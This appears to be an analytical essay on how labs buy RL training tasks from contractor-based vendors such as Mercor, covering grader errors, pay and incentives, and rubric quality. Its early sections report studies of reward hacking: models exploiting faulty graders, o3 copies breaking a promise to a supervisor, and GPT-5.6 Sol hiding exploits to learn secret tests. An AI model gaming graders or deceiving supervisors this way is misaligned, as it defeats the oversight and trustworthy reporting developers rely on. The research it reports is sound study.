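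Errors that a model can exploit are more dangerous than random ones. In one controlled experiment that Gupta and Joshi describe, the grader for simple arithmetic-style tasks wrongly accepted answers containing the word "python". The model's accuracy fell to 0.6 percent, compared with 85.6 percent under a correct grader. The model didn't learn to use another trigger that worked only half the time. Similar failures occur without planted errors. One language-model judge tended to approve answers that began like reasoning. After a model was trained against that judge, 94 percent of its outputs consisted of "Thought Process:".

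Yet many weak tests do little harm. In another experiment, programming tests that accepted some wrong solutions raised the training reward by about 8 points but left accuracy on other problems almost unchanged. The model didn't learn to exploit them more over 800 training steps. According to the survey, a model's ability to find and repeat an error matters more than how often the error occurs. A buyer therefore can't judge a batch by its error rate alone, since one reliable trick may do more harm than many scattered mistakes. Training can reinforce a trick only if the model is capable enough to produce it, so a frontier model may exploit a grader that seemed safe with a weaker model.

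This evidence covers only part of what labs buy. Of the 46 studies in the survey that trained a model, 44 used a Qwen model. Most of the tasks were mathematical, and the models rarely had more than 32 billion parameters. Gupta and Joshi found no training studies of grader errors in long agentic tasks, such as working through a customer database, so how much a faulty office task harms a trained model is still largely a guess.

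### Whether learned hacking spreads

A model that learns to cheat on faulty tasks may also behave worse elsewhere. Hacking can also spread through imitation, because labs keep trajectories that pass the grader and train other models on them. In a study that Gupta and Joshi describe, researchers trained six models on trajectories, only 1.2 percent of which contained hacking. During the RL that followed, two models began hacking within 100 steps and their real performance collapsed. The other four hacked little or not at all. Discarding trajectories that hadn't really solved the task removed the problem, but that requires a better check than the original grader.

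Reward hacking may also change how a model behaves on tasks unrelated to the original fault. In November 2025, MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic published a study of reward hacking in production training environments. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026), Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues cite that study as evidence that training on open reward hacking increases misbehaviour on prompts unlike those used in training. They attribute this to the model coming to treat the grader's approval as a goal separate from doing the task.

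One countermeasure is inoculation prompting, in which developers state in the training prompt that the hack is allowed, so the model isn't rewarded for going against its instructions. Højmark and colleagues describe this as a partial remedy that can still lead to undesirable behaviour in new situations.

Researchers at Apollo Research and OpenAI measured whether a model follows its grader when the grader rewards something different from what other people want. They took several versions of OpenAI's o3 from a training run for capabilities that included no safety training, and trained two copies of each version on thousands of invented documents. One copy's documents said that graders reward one style of Python code and users prefer another, and the other copy's documents said the reverse. If each copy writes in the style that its documents said graders reward, the model is following the grader.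 Later versions followed the grader more than earlier ones, on average across 14 coding evaluations. Their response to conflicts that didn't involve the grader changed comparatively little.

The researchers also tested honesty by having a model promise a supervisor not to use a restricted tool that it then needed to finish the task. One copy of the model had read that graders reward finishing the task and OpenAI's leadership prefers honesty. The other had read that graders reward honesty and the leadership prefers finishing the task. For a late version of o3, the first copy broke its promise 87 percent of the time and the second 9 percent. For an early version, the figures were 40 and 24 percent. Before reading any documents, the late version broke its promise about as often as the first copy did, so the gap arose mainly because reading that graders reward honesty made the second copy more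 honest.

This doesn't show that faulty tasks caused the change, since the researchers compared stages of one run and didn't vary task quality. They also tested a version of gpt-oss-120b, an open OpenAI model, that Redwood Research had trained to reward-hack. Its coding style differed by 86 percentage points between the two sets of documents, compared with 33 for the ordinary model. A shorter account, *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*, adds that a version of Kimi K2.5 trained to hack changed much less; Redwood had already judged that this model had picked up hacking less strongly. A model can also hack out of narrow habit, for example by always skipping difficult tests, without any general tendency to work out what graders want.

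*Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (vigji, December 2026) reports an attempt to repeat the experiment on Olmo 3, an open model with published versions from before and after RL. The effect did not appear, so RL doesn't always make a model follow its grader. It isn't clear why the results differed.

Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), by van der Weij and colleagues, offers a mathematical framework for measuring which training pressures make a trait more common. It predicts that, for a fixed amount of compute, more varied training favours strategies that work across many environments, including seeking reward. *Physics of RL*, an earlier post, reached a similar hypothesis from a toy model. Working out what the grader rewards can help a model in every environment, unlike a trick that exploits one test file. If this is right, a lab can't rely on variety to stop reward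 hacking, and buying from a dozen vendors with weak graders might even encourage hacking that works across environments.

### Whether better environments would bring a sudden jump

In *Trust me bro, just one more RL scale up* (2025), Ryan Greenblatt argues against the view that AI progress will jump well above its existing trend once labs get good RL environments. The people he was replying to thought that labs had so far scaled up RL with poor environments, whose faulty tasks held models back.

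Greenblatt agrees that environment quality matters a lot. But he thinks labs had been improving their environments all along, and that this accounted for a substantial part of the progress in late 2024 and 2025. The trend is the sum of many such improvements, each of which can feel like a breakthrough to the people working on it. Labs would then need to keep improving environments just for progress to stay on trend.

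One objection is that labs had only just begun to take environments seriously, so most of the benefit was still to come. Greenblatt replied that labs would have to take the extra effort from other work that was nearly as useful. He accepted that progress would speed up if environments were both neglected and a much better investment than anything else, but he saw little public evidence for that. Another objection is that AI models would soon build good environments themselves. He expected their help to increase gradually rather than all at once. A third is that labs were botching their training runs and would soon stop. He thought they would always botch some, because they keep moving to larger scales, and that even a fourfold gain in effective compute would add only about half a year of progress.

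A commenter pointed out that he relied on METR's measurements of how long a task AI models can complete, and that this trend was noisy and covered only about two years. Another thought labs typically need about two years to turn a new idea into a well-made frontier model, so good RL training would arrive in 2026 or 2027.

Some of what Greenblatt expected has happened. He thought a lab could sensibly spend 5% of its budget, or about $1 billion, on environments. Anthropic reportedly discussed spending that much, and the suppliers' fast-growing revenues suggest that labs are buying more.

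It is harder to say whether capability jumped as a result. AI has advanced quickly since 2025, but Greenblatt expected fast progress even without a jump. On the trend he used, models would complete half of all easily checked month-long software tasks by about 2028. Even if progress had clearly beaten that trend, better environments would be only one possible cause, because labs were also increasing their compute.

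Labs may still be training models on faulty tasks. Højmark and colleagues cite METR's 2026 evaluation of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, in which the model hid exploits in its intermediate submissions to extract information about a task's secret tests. METR detected cheating more often in Sol than in any other public model it had evaluated with the same setup. Poor training tasks are one possible reason, though METR's result doesn't establish the cause.

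If Greenblatt is right, a lab that buys better tasks should expect to keep pace with its competitors, not get far ahead of them. Buying poor tasks would slow the lab's progress, which is harder to trace to a vendor than a collapsed training run.

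## Buying from vendors that use contractors

Mercor and its competitors usually hire their freelancers for one project at a time. Two detailed accounts of this work appeared in 2026. Sequoia Capital's *How RL Environments Are Built, and Why They're Your AI Moat* is a recorded talk in which Foody, Mercor's chief executive, explained to firms that train their own models how the company makes and prices tasks. For *You Could Be Next*, an investigation for The Verge and New York Magazine, Josh Dzieza (2026) interviewed more than 30 people who produce training data for Mercor and other vendors. Most of them asked for pseudonyms because they feared retaliation.

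### From the order to the delivery

Mercor's customers usually order by the task, at prices from $50 to $10,000. In Foody's example, a customer likes a certain kind of legal environment and pays $2,000 a task for more of it. Foody also described a task that takes ten hours of work at $150 an hour, which costs Mercor $1,500. The company then adds a margin that depends on how unusual the task is. Mercor also sells ready-made datasets to several customers at once, and it still rents out a few experts by the hour.

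Foody said that some frontier labs might buy 50,000 tasks a month. If each task took ten hours, an order that size would take 1.5 million hours of work a quarter, and Mercor's whole network worked 2.5 million hours in the second quarter of 2026. So few of these tasks can take ten hours, and bulk orders probably consist mostly of quicker, cheaper ones.

To fill an order, Mercor advertises for people in the relevant profession. According to Contrary Research, the research arm of an investment firm, applicants spend 20 minutes in a video interview with an AI that asks about their CV and field. They can retake it up to three times, and some jobs add a written exercise grading a model's answers with a rubric. Those who pass must verify their identity, go through a background check and sign over the rights to their work before they can log any hours. Mercor doesn't earn anything at this stage either,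 but each extra AI interview costs it very little, so it has no reason to limit how many people apply. One of Dzieza's interviewees had applied for dozens of jobs and got three.

The interview mostly tests whether applicants know their profession, not whether they can write a grader that a model can't fool, though the written exercise comes closer to testing that. Hiring standards also vary with the job. In *I Work in Hollywood*, an essay for WIRED, Ruth Fowler (2026) recalls giving her opinion on some AI-generated paragraphs about a soldier and getting work as a "generalist" six weeks later, at $52 an hour.

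New contractors join a Slack channel where managers announce that tasks are available. A worker called Katya said people on one project would "jump on them like piranhas" before they ran out. Contractors usually earn nothing while they wait, and the vendor earns nothing while the lab has the project on hold. In the Communications Workers of America's *Ghost Workers in the AI Machine*, a survey of 160 US data workers, 66 percent said they waited at least three hours a week for tasks, and only 30 percent said they got paid when there were none. But these workers earned a median of $15 an hour, so most of them probably did simpler work than writing RL tasks.

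For a task based on office work, a team first builds what Mercor calls a world, which contains the emails, files and chat messages of an invented project. *APEX-Agents* (Vidgen, Mann et al., 2026) describes how Mercor did this for a benchmark. Bankers, consultants and lawyers played roles such as partner or customer for five to ten days, producing worlds with an average of 166 files each. Experts then wrote tasks that required those files, tested the tasks on frontier models and made them harder. They also wrote a rubric and a reference answer for each task.

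The contractor earns an hourly rate for this work, with a target time for each task, and the vendor earns a price per task. Neither earns more for spending another hour making sure the rubric accepts an unusual but correct answer, unless a reviewer would otherwise send the task back.

Other contractors review the tasks. Foody said Mercor also has the model it wants to improve attempt a task ten times and scores the attempts with the rubric. People and AI systems then check the scores, he said. For 96 of the 480 benchmark tasks, Mercor had experts who hadn't written or reviewed the task do it from scratch, and they found minor problems in 10 percent of those tasks. Mercor may take more care over a benchmark that carries its name than over an order for 50,000 tasks. Reviewers are paid by the hour, and nobody earns more if the task later proves sound in training.

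If a task belongs to a ready-made dataset, the vendor can sell it again. This gives the vendor more reason to fix mistakes, because a fix improves the product for every later buyer. The contractor who wrote the task earns nothing from later sales and usually doesn't know which lab bought it or whether the lab's model learned anything from it.

Contractors sign confidentiality agreements, so they can't describe their work in any detail to other vendors. Matthew McMullen, an industry executive, told Dzieza that workers can't demand what they are worth if they can't prove what they have done. Good task writers therefore have trouble getting better pay from another vendor, which is one of the conditions for adverse selection.

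### When a project goes over budget

People in the industry explained to Dzieza why pay often falls during a project. A lab finds that its model is weak at chemistry and orders chemistry tasks. The vendor's chemists deliver a batch, and work stops while the lab checks how the tasks affect the model. Then the lab asks for something slightly different. The new tasks take longer than the vendor budgeted for, so the vendor cuts pay or tries to make people work faster.

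In Foody's figures, a $2,000 task takes 10 hours at $150 an hour, which leaves the vendor $500. If new instructions raise the time to 14 hours, the labour costs $2,100 and the vendor loses $100 on each task. To get back its $500 margin, it has to cut pay to about $107 an hour or get people to finish the longer task in the original 10 hours.

Nearly every worker Dzieza interviewed said that demands had grown while pay and target times had shrunk. On one project, Katya had to write rubrics as before and also make the model fail, in the same time and for $8 an hour less. The target time for a retail expert who wrote tasks about inventory dashboards fell from eight hours to five and then to three and a half. If workers keep to the final target, the vendor saves 56 percent of the labour cost of each task.

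Some contractors exceeded the time target and hid the extra time. Mercor tracked hours with a program called Insightful, which recorded what contractors did on their computers. A television producer called Chris switched it off while he read instructions, and if he went over the target, he switched it off and kept working unpaid. He had seen people admit in Slack that they had exceeded a target, then disappear from the project the next day. Hiding time would make the vendor's records understate how long the work took, which could make an unrealistic target look reasonable.

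In the clearest case of a pay cut, Mercor closed a project in November 2025 that paid about 5,000 people $21 an hour to label Instagram videos for Meta. It then invited them to do the same work on a new project for $16 an hour. A Mercor spokesperson told Dzieza that project-based work can pause or end at any time, and that many complaints came from people who expected something like a full-time job.

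The interviews don't show how common these conditions are, and people with complaints may have been more willing to talk. Some contractors do well, such as a playwright Dzieza met who made $10,000 a month, and Advisor Perspectives' *Some AI Gig Workers Make $1,000 an Hour. Can That Last?* (2026) reports that Mercor's contractors call the pay excellent. But the union survey also found time pressure. More than half of the workers with an estimated time for each task said it was often too short to do the task accurately, and 87 percent of all respondents said they regularly got tasks they had too little training for. The union campaigns for these workers, so it too has an interest in the findings.

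These sources show that contractors have reasons to do worse work, but none of them measured the quality of the tasks. A batch of faulty tasks would be stronger evidence.

### Who stays after a pay cut

A pay cut can lower quality through adverse selection, by driving away good workers. Katya found the $16 rate appalling and applied for a job in a coffee shop. Others stayed because they needed the money, even in states where $16 was below the minimum wage. Task writers might respond differently, since their work takes more skill than labelling videos.

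Many contractors are more skilled than the wages they could earn elsewhere suggest. Chris lost his television work when the show began using ChatGPT to draft episodes, and he knew award-winning producers and directors who were training AI to get by. Bianet's *Humans in the machine* (2026) describes a workforce of laid-off professionals, underemployed writers, full-time employees with side jobs and recent graduates with advanced degrees. When experienced people can't find work in their own fields, a vendor can hire good writers cheaply, but it could lose them if their industries recovered.

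A vendor that dismisses contractors for missing a target time keeps those who work fast and those who underreport their hours. Some of the people it dismisses may have been slow because they were checking their work.

The retail expert's behavior is an example of moral hazard, because she stayed on the project and changed how she worked. When her target fell to three and a half hours, she switched off Insightful and asked Copilot and ChatGPT how to change her prompt so that they couldn't answer it. Then she had another chatbot make the prompt sound more human.

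A vendor could use its own records to tell adverse selection from lower effort. If the people who leave after a pay cut had been writing better tasks than those who stay, the cut has caused adverse selection. If the people who stay now write worse tasks than before, they are probably putting in less effort. Someone outside the project would have to recheck a sample of tasks from before and after the cut, because the reviewers may be hurrying too. Labs could ask for these results with the writers' names removed.

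### Contractors who use AI

Vendors are selling human expertise, so they forbid contractors from secretly having a chatbot do the work. *People Training OpenAI's AI Fired for Using AI to Train the AI* (Cox, 2026, 404 Media) reports that several contractors on OpenAI projects lost their jobs for breaking this rule. One contractor said it happened "all the time". Another admitted to using AI and shared a termination letter that mentioned problems with the "authenticity" of their work. Two of the people Cox interviewed worked for Mercor, which said that its contracts strictly prohibit using language models to complete projects, that it invests heavily in detecting misuse, and that it immediately removes anyone it confirms has broken the rule.

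The dismissals include only people who got caught. Reviewers look for repetitive wording, AI-style punctuation and work finished suspiciously fast. An internal document tells them not to use AI detection tools, because the tools are unreliable, or to tell contractors which signs raised suspicion. Someone who rewrites the text with a second chatbot, as the retail expert did, could easily avoid suspicion.

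At least some of these contractors were rating ChatGPT's answers, so the article doesn't show how often people use AI to write RL tasks. A fourth contractor, who had worked for several AI companies, admitted to choosing answers at random or deliberately picking the worst. A reviewer might mistake this sabotage for poor judgement. The contractor doubted that it made much difference among hundreds of other raters.

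Using AI to write a rubric can do more damage than using it to tidy up a prompt. In the Sequoia Capital talk, Foody argued that a model can't reliably write criteria that catch its own mistakes. If a lab wants to improve Anthropic's Fable and has Fable write the rubric, for instance, half the criteria might be wrong, which he considers too much noise for training. He allows for exceptions in programming and when a stronger model writes tasks for a weaker one. Mercor benefits from the view that people are necessary, but it's plausible that a model would miss its own mistakes.

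Foody also said that experts should "definitely" use Claude or ChatGPT to build the files in an environment, and that writing tasks and graders is much more efficient with an AI assistant. This is hard to reconcile with a strict ban, unless the ban covers only tools that Mercor hasn't approved. A lab that pays for expert-written tasks should ask which parts the experts wrote themselves, and especially who chose the rubric's criteria.

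### Which tasks suit contractors

Vidgen and colleagues describe a benchmark that gives an idea of what contractors can produce. They estimated that a professional would need 1.8 hours for an average task, and the experts who redid a sample took 1.4 hours. For 422 of the 480 tasks, the model only has to reply with a message, not create or edit a file. A rubric has about four criteria, and many of the banking tasks ask for a single number, such as a company's price-to-earnings ratio.

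These tasks can still be difficult, since the number may depend on many intermediate calculations. When the benchmark came out in January 2026, the best model passed only 24 percent of its tasks. But such tasks suit a vendor that often replaces its workers. Once the world exists, different people can write tasks for it separately, and a reviewer can check a number or a short answer more quickly than a 40-page report.

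Vendors also look for tasks that current models usually fail. Foody's ideal is a task that a model fails on a single attempt but solves once or twice in 16 attempts. But models also fail impossible tasks, so choosing tasks that models usually fail lets in more faulty ones.

Finding such tasks gets harder as models improve. A worker with a master's degree in linguistics told Dzieza that he used to submit three or four rubrics a week, but by late 2025 he was lucky to manage one. The others on his project had the same trouble, and the project soon ended. If a vendor kept the old target time, even a good writer could rarely meet it.

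Contractors are a poorer fit for longer tasks. Foody expects labs to want tasks that would take a person 100 or even 1,000 hours. A contractor with half a day per task can't work through one of these to see whether the grader is fair. Tasks are also hard to repair if the person who wrote them has left by the time the lab finds a fault. Mercor already sells some tasks that take people up to a month, so vendors can organize such work if a customer pays for it, but they would probably have to keep the same people for much longer.

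Tasks that involve colleagues are also scarce. Foody says that for most people he asks, 60 or 70 percent of their tasks involve interacting with others, but that only about 1 percent of evaluations measure this. Mercor's worlds contain emails between invented colleagues, but a model that reads old emails doesn't have to persuade anyone or deal with a colleague who changes their mind.

### Speed and breadth

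Contractors are useful to labs because the expertise they need changes quickly. A lab may need chemists one month, only organic chemists the next, and then biologists or people who design school syllabuses. If it employed all of them, many would have nothing to do for much of the year. Vendors also recruit from a wider range of professions than most labs could themselves. Dzieza found vendors advertising for chefs, private investigators, police sergeants and wildlife-conservation scientists. Mercor says about 30,000 professionals work on its platform each week.

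Mercor's competitors offer similar services but recruit in different places. According to Contrary Research, Handshake runs a careers site for 18 million students and graduates and checks their work on its own platform. Turing started out matching software developers with employers and has more than three million in its pool. Surge promotes the quality of its data and advertises Supreme Court litigators and McKinsey principals. Scale AI claims to have more than 700,000 people with degrees. Its gig platform, Outlier, has recruited journalists, including a recent graduate interviewed in Nieman Lab's *Meet the journalists training AI models for Meta and OpenAI* (2025).

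These claims are about the people who have signed up, and a lab still doesn't know which of those people will write its tasks. Switching vendors doesn't guarantee better working conditions either. Contractors on Surge's platform may log in to find no tasks and no explanation, which they call "the dash of death".

### Mercor's training runs

Mercor has tested whether training on its tasks improves a model. *Scaling Data leads to SOTA Legal Performance on APEX-Agents* (Foody, Vidgen et al., 2026) reports that the startup Applied Compute trained GLM-4.7, an open Chinese model, on almost 2,000 expert-written tasks. Foody said in a talk that there were 1,800 tasks and that the compute cost about $500,000. Training raised the model's single-attempt pass rate on corporate law tasks from 4.7 to 26.6 percent, the best result of any model at the time. The best frontier models now score above 80 percent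 on the whole benchmark, according to Mercor's *Frontier data for frontier AI*.

At $2,000 each, the 1,800 tasks would cost $3.6 million, or seven times as much as the compute. The price of tasks can therefore matter much more to a small company that trains an open model than to a frontier lab.

An earlier run is more informative about the tasks' quality. For *Expert data drives model performance*, Foody, Vidgen and Robinson (2026) had Applied Compute train GLM-4.6 on 874 tasks without removing or correcting any. The model's pass rate nearly doubled overall, from 3.8 percent, and tripled in corporate law. This shows that the tasks were good enough to use as delivered, but a model can improve even when a fair number of its tasks are faulty.

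These gains are also possible with public software. Mercor and the developers of SkyRL, a public training system, used 1,928 tasks to raise the pass rate of Alibaba's Qwen3.5-397B from 16.1 to 27.3 percent (Mercor, *Training frontier knowledge work agents*, 2026). They published the training script and the finished model, so outsiders can check its scores.

Some evidence also suggests that the model learned more than how to do well on Mercor's own benchmark. *Generalization results from training on the APEX-Agents dev set* (Robinson, 2026) reports how the trained version of GLM-4.7 did on two benchmarks from other organizations. Its score rose from 26.5 to 34.6 percent on Toolathalon, which tests the use of software tools. On GDPval, where human experts compare a model's work with a professional's, the share of comparisons it won or tied rose from 55.0 to 62.7 percent, though this comes from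 a single run. On an older Mercor benchmark, the model improved in medicine, even though the training tasks didn't cover it. Its finance score fell slightly despite training on finance tasks, but the drop was small enough to be due to chance.

The rise from 4.7 to 26.6 percent is hard to interpret, partly because the original and trained models ran in different harnesses (the software that gives a model its tools and passes back the results). Mercor notes that the original model's harness often improves scores, so the true gain could be larger than the reported one. But harnesses can make a big difference in either direction. In the September project, repairing the harness raised a smaller Qwen model's average score from 22.7 to 28.7 percent without any training, about as much as one pass through the training tasks would have added.

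Second, the benchmark's rubrics checked only whether the right answer appeared somewhere in a response. According to *Introducing APEX-Agents 1.1* (Bennett, Vidgen and colleagues, 2026), Mercor discovered in July that models were raising their scores by giving several answers to questions with only one correct answer. Experts had written the rubrics and the tasks had gone through several rounds of review, but the fault remained until models exploited it. Mercor then had experts audit the tasks three times, kept 240 of them and introduced a stricter grader. Some older models' pass rates fell by more than 20 percent under the new grader.

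Applied Compute's model may have benefited from this weakness. Its answers were about three times as long as the original model's. In February, Mercor took this moderate increase as a sign that the model wasn't just listing possible answers, and pointed out that the original model often gave up with a short message. The July discovery makes that less reassuring. Scoring both models again with the new grader, in the same harness, would show how much of the gain was real. The better results on GDPval, where human experts judged the work, suggest that at least some of it was.

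Even a clean result would only show that contractors' tasks can improve a model, because Mercor didn't compare its tasks with anyone else's. Mercor also sells the tasks and wrote the benchmark. For a fair comparison, a lab would spend equal amounts on tasks from contractors, tasks from full-time writers and tasks generated by a program. It would then train a copy of the same model on each set with equal compute, repeat the runs to allow for chance, and score every trained model in the same harness on a benchmark that none of the suppliers wrote.

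A vendor could test its own methods more cheaply by randomly assigning contractors different hourly rates and target times, then having outsiders check the tasks. Mercor has the writers and the training experience to do this, but it would have little reason to publish the results if the cheaper tasks were just as good.

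## Recruiting experts who earn more in their own profession

The argument for adverse selection depends on good task writers being able to earn more elsewhere, but some task writing also pays well. In November 2026, Mercor gave the average rate on its contracts as $90 an hour. The median US lawyer with a salaried job earns $76.76 an hour, according to Wagedex's *Lawyer Salary*, which reproduces official figures for May 2025. A vendor can pay more per hour than many law firms do. It has more trouble attracting people near the top of a profession and people who won't leave a steady job for irregular work.

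### Advertised rates and official wages

Figures for Mercor's average differ a little. Another page on its site gives a figure of more than $95, and EconoTimes' *AI Training Listings Offer Civil Rights Attorneys Up to $400 an Hour* (2026) reports $110 for October. Less specialized work pays far less. Mercor's *AI Trainer Salary*, a guide for job seekers, puts the average for all AI trainers at $31 an hour and the usual range for experts at $75 to $200.

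Some adverts offer more. *AI Labs Pay Lawyers $400 an Hour to Train Models* (PYMNTS, 2026) cites a Bloomberg report of adverts offering up to $400 an hour for civil rights attorneys, $170 for condensed matter physicists and $120 for software engineers. But adverts don't show how many people are paid these rates, or for how many hours.

AITraining.jobs' *The AI Training Rate Card* compares the median rates that platforms advertised in the four weeks to December 4, 2026. The table shows the highest and lowest of these medians beside official US pay figures for May 2025. The official figure for lawyers is a median, and the others are means.

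| Field | Highest platform median | Lowest platform median | Official pay per hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Law | $141 | $20 | Lawyers: $77 |
| Medicine and nursing | $180 | $37 | Registered nurses: $49; cardiologists: $219 |
| Finance and accounting | $180 | $18 | All business and financial operations jobs: $46 |

The gap between platforms is partly due to hiring in different countries, but it is also large among jobs open to US residents. For law, medicine and finance together, the median was $300 an hour at Surge and $24 at another platform, Volga Partners.

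Even highly paid specialists may earn more from AI training work than from their own profession, but this depends on the platform. The average US radiologist earned $571,000 in 2025, according to Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), which is about $275 an hour for a 40-hour week. Mercor has paid radiologists up to $375 an hour, according to the news site Ben's Bites, which summarized a Financial Times profile. Outlier advertises radiology work at up to $120 an hour. Rates also depend on the job. In November 2026, OpenTrain AI advertised $30 to $55 an hour for clinicians to outline regions of medical images, and $80 to $285 for cardiac imaging specialists to review a model's diagnostic reasoning.

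The official figures understate what the best-paid professionals earn. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Occupational Employment and Wages* (2026) leaves out the self-employed and partners in unincorporated firms, which include many law partnerships. It also excludes overtime and most bonuses.

Billing rates have the opposite problem, because they also cover the firm's costs and profit. Suppose a firm bills a first-year associate's time at $500 an hour (an invented rate) for 1,800 hours a year, and pays the associate $235,000. The associate earns about $131 for each billed hour, and less for each hour worked, since some work isn't billable. A vendor's offer of $150 an hour would be less than a third of the billing rate but more than the associate's pay. A partner who shares in the profits gains more from an extra billed hour, so the billing rate, after allowing for overheads, is a better guide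 to the partner's outside wage.

### A junior and a senior lawyer

Official statistics don't separate lawyers by experience, so the 25th percentile of pay stands in here for a junior lawyer and the 90th for a senior one. Office Blues, a site that republishes the official data, lists these as $102,990 and $351,600 a year, or about $50 and $169 an hour at 40 hours a week.

If benefits such as health insurance are worth another 25 percent of salary, both lawyers earn more per hour than these figures suggest, but working 50 hours a week instead of 40 would offset the difference.

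Suppose a platform offers each of them $141 an hour, the highest median for law in the table. Contractors aren't paid for the time they spend applying and waiting for tasks. If they are paid for three hours out of every four, the offer works out to $106 an hour. The junior would gain $56 an hour by switching, and the senior would lose $63. The junior would still gain if the platform paid for only two hours in five. The senior would gain only from an offer of more than $225 an hour, and some advertised rates are that high.

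Juniors at the highest-paying law firms would not gain, though. In June 2026 the law firm Milbank raised salaries to $235,000 for first-year associates and $455,000 for eighth-year associates, and more than a dozen firms matched it within two weeks, according to Bloomberg Government's *Latest Associate Pay Raises Reflect Start of ‘Prestige Law’ Era* (2026). By the same calculation, a first-year associate at Milbank earns $113 an hour, slightly more than the platform offers. An associate who left for the platform would also give up a salary that nearly doubles in seven years. If these firms hire the best graduates, the juniors who find the platform attractive will be weaker than average, as the self-selection model predicts.

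Experts who switch full-time also need the platform to have full-time work for them. According to the Financial Times profile, Mercor paid about $2 million a day to about 30,000 experts at an average of $95 an hour. That averages about five hours a week per expert, or about $24,000 a year. Some experts work much more than that, but few lawyers could count on replacing a salary this way.

Most experts therefore keep their main job if they have one. A salaried lawyer isn't paid for extra hours at that job, which at most improve the chance of a bonus or promotion. The senior who would lose $63 an hour by switching might therefore still write tasks on a Sunday for $141 an hour. A partner is more likely to refuse, because partners can increase their income by doing more client work.

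The terms of a project can prevent experts from doing it alongside their regular job. A Mercor recruiting message reproduced on the website Pubrio offers British legal experts $1,000 to $1,300 a day for three weeks, at 30 to 40 hours a week. That is between $125 and $217 an hour, but a lawyer with clients can rarely leave them for three weeks. A vendor that offered the same hourly rate for ten hours a week would probably recruit more practising lawyers.

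Practising lawyers have other reasons to hesitate. They can't use a client's documents, so they have to invent the facts of each case or take them from public sources. They may also need their firm's permission for outside work. A firm normally checks that new work doesn't conflict with existing clients' interests, which is difficult when the vendor won't name the lab. These constraints affect retired lawyers less, although they must still keep their clients' secrets.

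Some experts also dislike the idea of helping to automate their own profession. One person's refusal makes almost no difference to what models learn, because a lab can hire someone else, so a lawyer who thinks only about money should still accept. Someone who expects automation to reduce their other earnings might even find the offer more attractive. One Mercor contractor told Advisor Perspectives that they would never again make as much as they were making then. But people don't decide only on money, and a partner whose income depends on the future of a firm may feel differently from a contractor who has already lost a job.

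Low pay can offend the experts a buyer wants to recruit. Radiologists on the forum AuntMinnie (2019) discussed an offer of about $30 for reading 200 X-ray images. At that rate, a radiologist would have to read about 30 images a minute to match today's average hospital salary. One poster joked about taking the job and labelling everything "a butt", and another urged colleagues not to "sell to the lowest bidder".

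### Who takes the work

Bianet lists the people who do take this work, from laid-off professionals to recent graduates with advanced degrees, and its list fits these incentives. *Is Mercor the Future of the (White Collar) Gig Economy?*, by the newsletter writer gadallon, adds retired people, who can sell their expertise for a few hours a week. EconoTimes mentions a radiologist who did data work alongside a medical job and earned as much in an hour as another contractor earned in a week. Nobody has published how many contractors belong to each group.

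Whether recruits have jobs matters because losing a job lowers what a person can earn elsewhere without lowering their skill. An experienced analyst whose bank has closed their team may accept a rate that equally skilled analysts with jobs would refuse.

In the earlier invented example with four groups of writers, only the two groups with the lowest outside wages accepted $150 an hour, and 57.5 percent of their tasks were sound. If a fifth of each of the two higher-paid groups lost their jobs and also accepted $150, the share of sound tasks would rise to about 62 percent. In the original example, the vendor had to raise pay to $250 to reach 65 percent.

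This assumes that employers lay people off at random. If they let their weakest staff go first, the unemployed members of a profession will be less skilled than those still working, and the vendor gains less by recruiting them. Layoffs are closer to random when an office closes or a television series is cancelled, because everyone loses their job. Expertise also goes out of date. A retired partner may judge a negotiation very well but not know about a rule that changed last year.

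Low outside wages are a better guide to expertise among people at the start of their careers, who earn less partly because they know less. Testimonials on Outlier's site recommend its work to PhD students and graduates. They may know the theory of a subject better than someone who left university 20 years ago. That could be enough for a physics problem, but it is less likely to be enough for judging whether a client would accept a contract.

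A lab that buys tasks from a vendor could ask how long the vendor's writers have worked in their profession, and whether they are practising, between jobs or retired. The lab can't tell this from the hourly rate alone, because a writer paid $100 an hour might be a student who has never drafted a real contract or a former law firm partner who enjoys the work.

### What a senior partner adds to a rubric

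If senior practitioners stay away, someone else has to decide what counts as good work. Auriel's *Your Rubric Was Written by Someone Who Has Never Done the Job* compares two rubrics for a legal contract. In the first, an engineer who has spent an afternoon searching the web checks whether the contract exists, has the expected sections, follows the right format and falls within a certain word count. In the second, a senior partner with 15 years' experience checks whether the indemnification clause (which makes one side cover the other's losses) limits liability appropriately, whether the governing law fits the jurisdiction, and whether the other side could exploit an ambiguity in the payment terms.

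A capable model may learn nothing from the engineer's rubric, because all its drafts may have the right sections and length and so get the same score. If the drafts vary in length, training will push them into the required range whether or not they protect the client. The partner's rubric can give the drafts different scores based on something a client would pay for.

Auriel says this failure is common in both closed and open-source labs, but she gives no measurements. Her example also compares two extremes. A lawyer with three years' experience could probably check the governing law and might catch an unenforceable non-compete clause. She says that a first-year associate and a senior partner would score the same contract very differently. To find out how much seniority improves a rubric, a lab could have both write rubrics for the same contracts, then ask experienced lawyers to compare the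 drafts that score highest on each, without telling them who wrote each rubric.

A senior expert's criteria can also be harder to apply. A program can count words reliably, but a model that grades payment terms for ambiguity needs some legal judgement. The criterion "Limits liability appropriately" doesn't help such a grader much unless the partner explains what would be appropriate for this client and this deal. Auriel recommends that rubric writers also explain how they arrived at their rubrics. She also likes to collect experts' rankings of whole answers, so the training team can notice when a rubric's scores disagree with the rankings.

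Practitioners also know which parts of a job matter. Auriel argues in *Your Tasks Are Not Grounded in Economic Reality* that tasks should match work people really do and pay for. She contrasts the $200-an-hour part of a job, such as planning a contract negotiation, with the $15-an-hour part, such as filling in template fields. Before ordering tasks, a team should know how many people do the job and how they spend their time. Official wage statistics can help show how many people work in an occupation, but they give one figure for all of a lawyer's work, so someone who has done the work has to identify which hours the client was really paying for.

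An outsider is likely to choose tasks that are easy to describe and check, and these tend to be the less valuable parts of the job. Those parts can still be worth automating if they take up a lot of time, but a lab that pays lawyers' rates for template-filling tasks is wasting most of the expertise it pays for.

### Which occupations have been covered

Mercor's *A benchmark map of the US economy* gives some idea of which kinds of work get attention. It uses O*NET, a US government database of 923 occupations and their 18,797 tasks, such as drafting legal documents. Mercor had a language model match the prompts in 29 benchmarks to these tasks and compared some of the matches with experts' judgements. An occupation counts as covered if at least one of its tasks has five or more prompts. By this standard, the benchmarks cover 208 occupations but only 924 tasks, or about 5 percent. Mercor estimates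 that Americans spend 90 percent of their working hours on tasks with little or no coverage.

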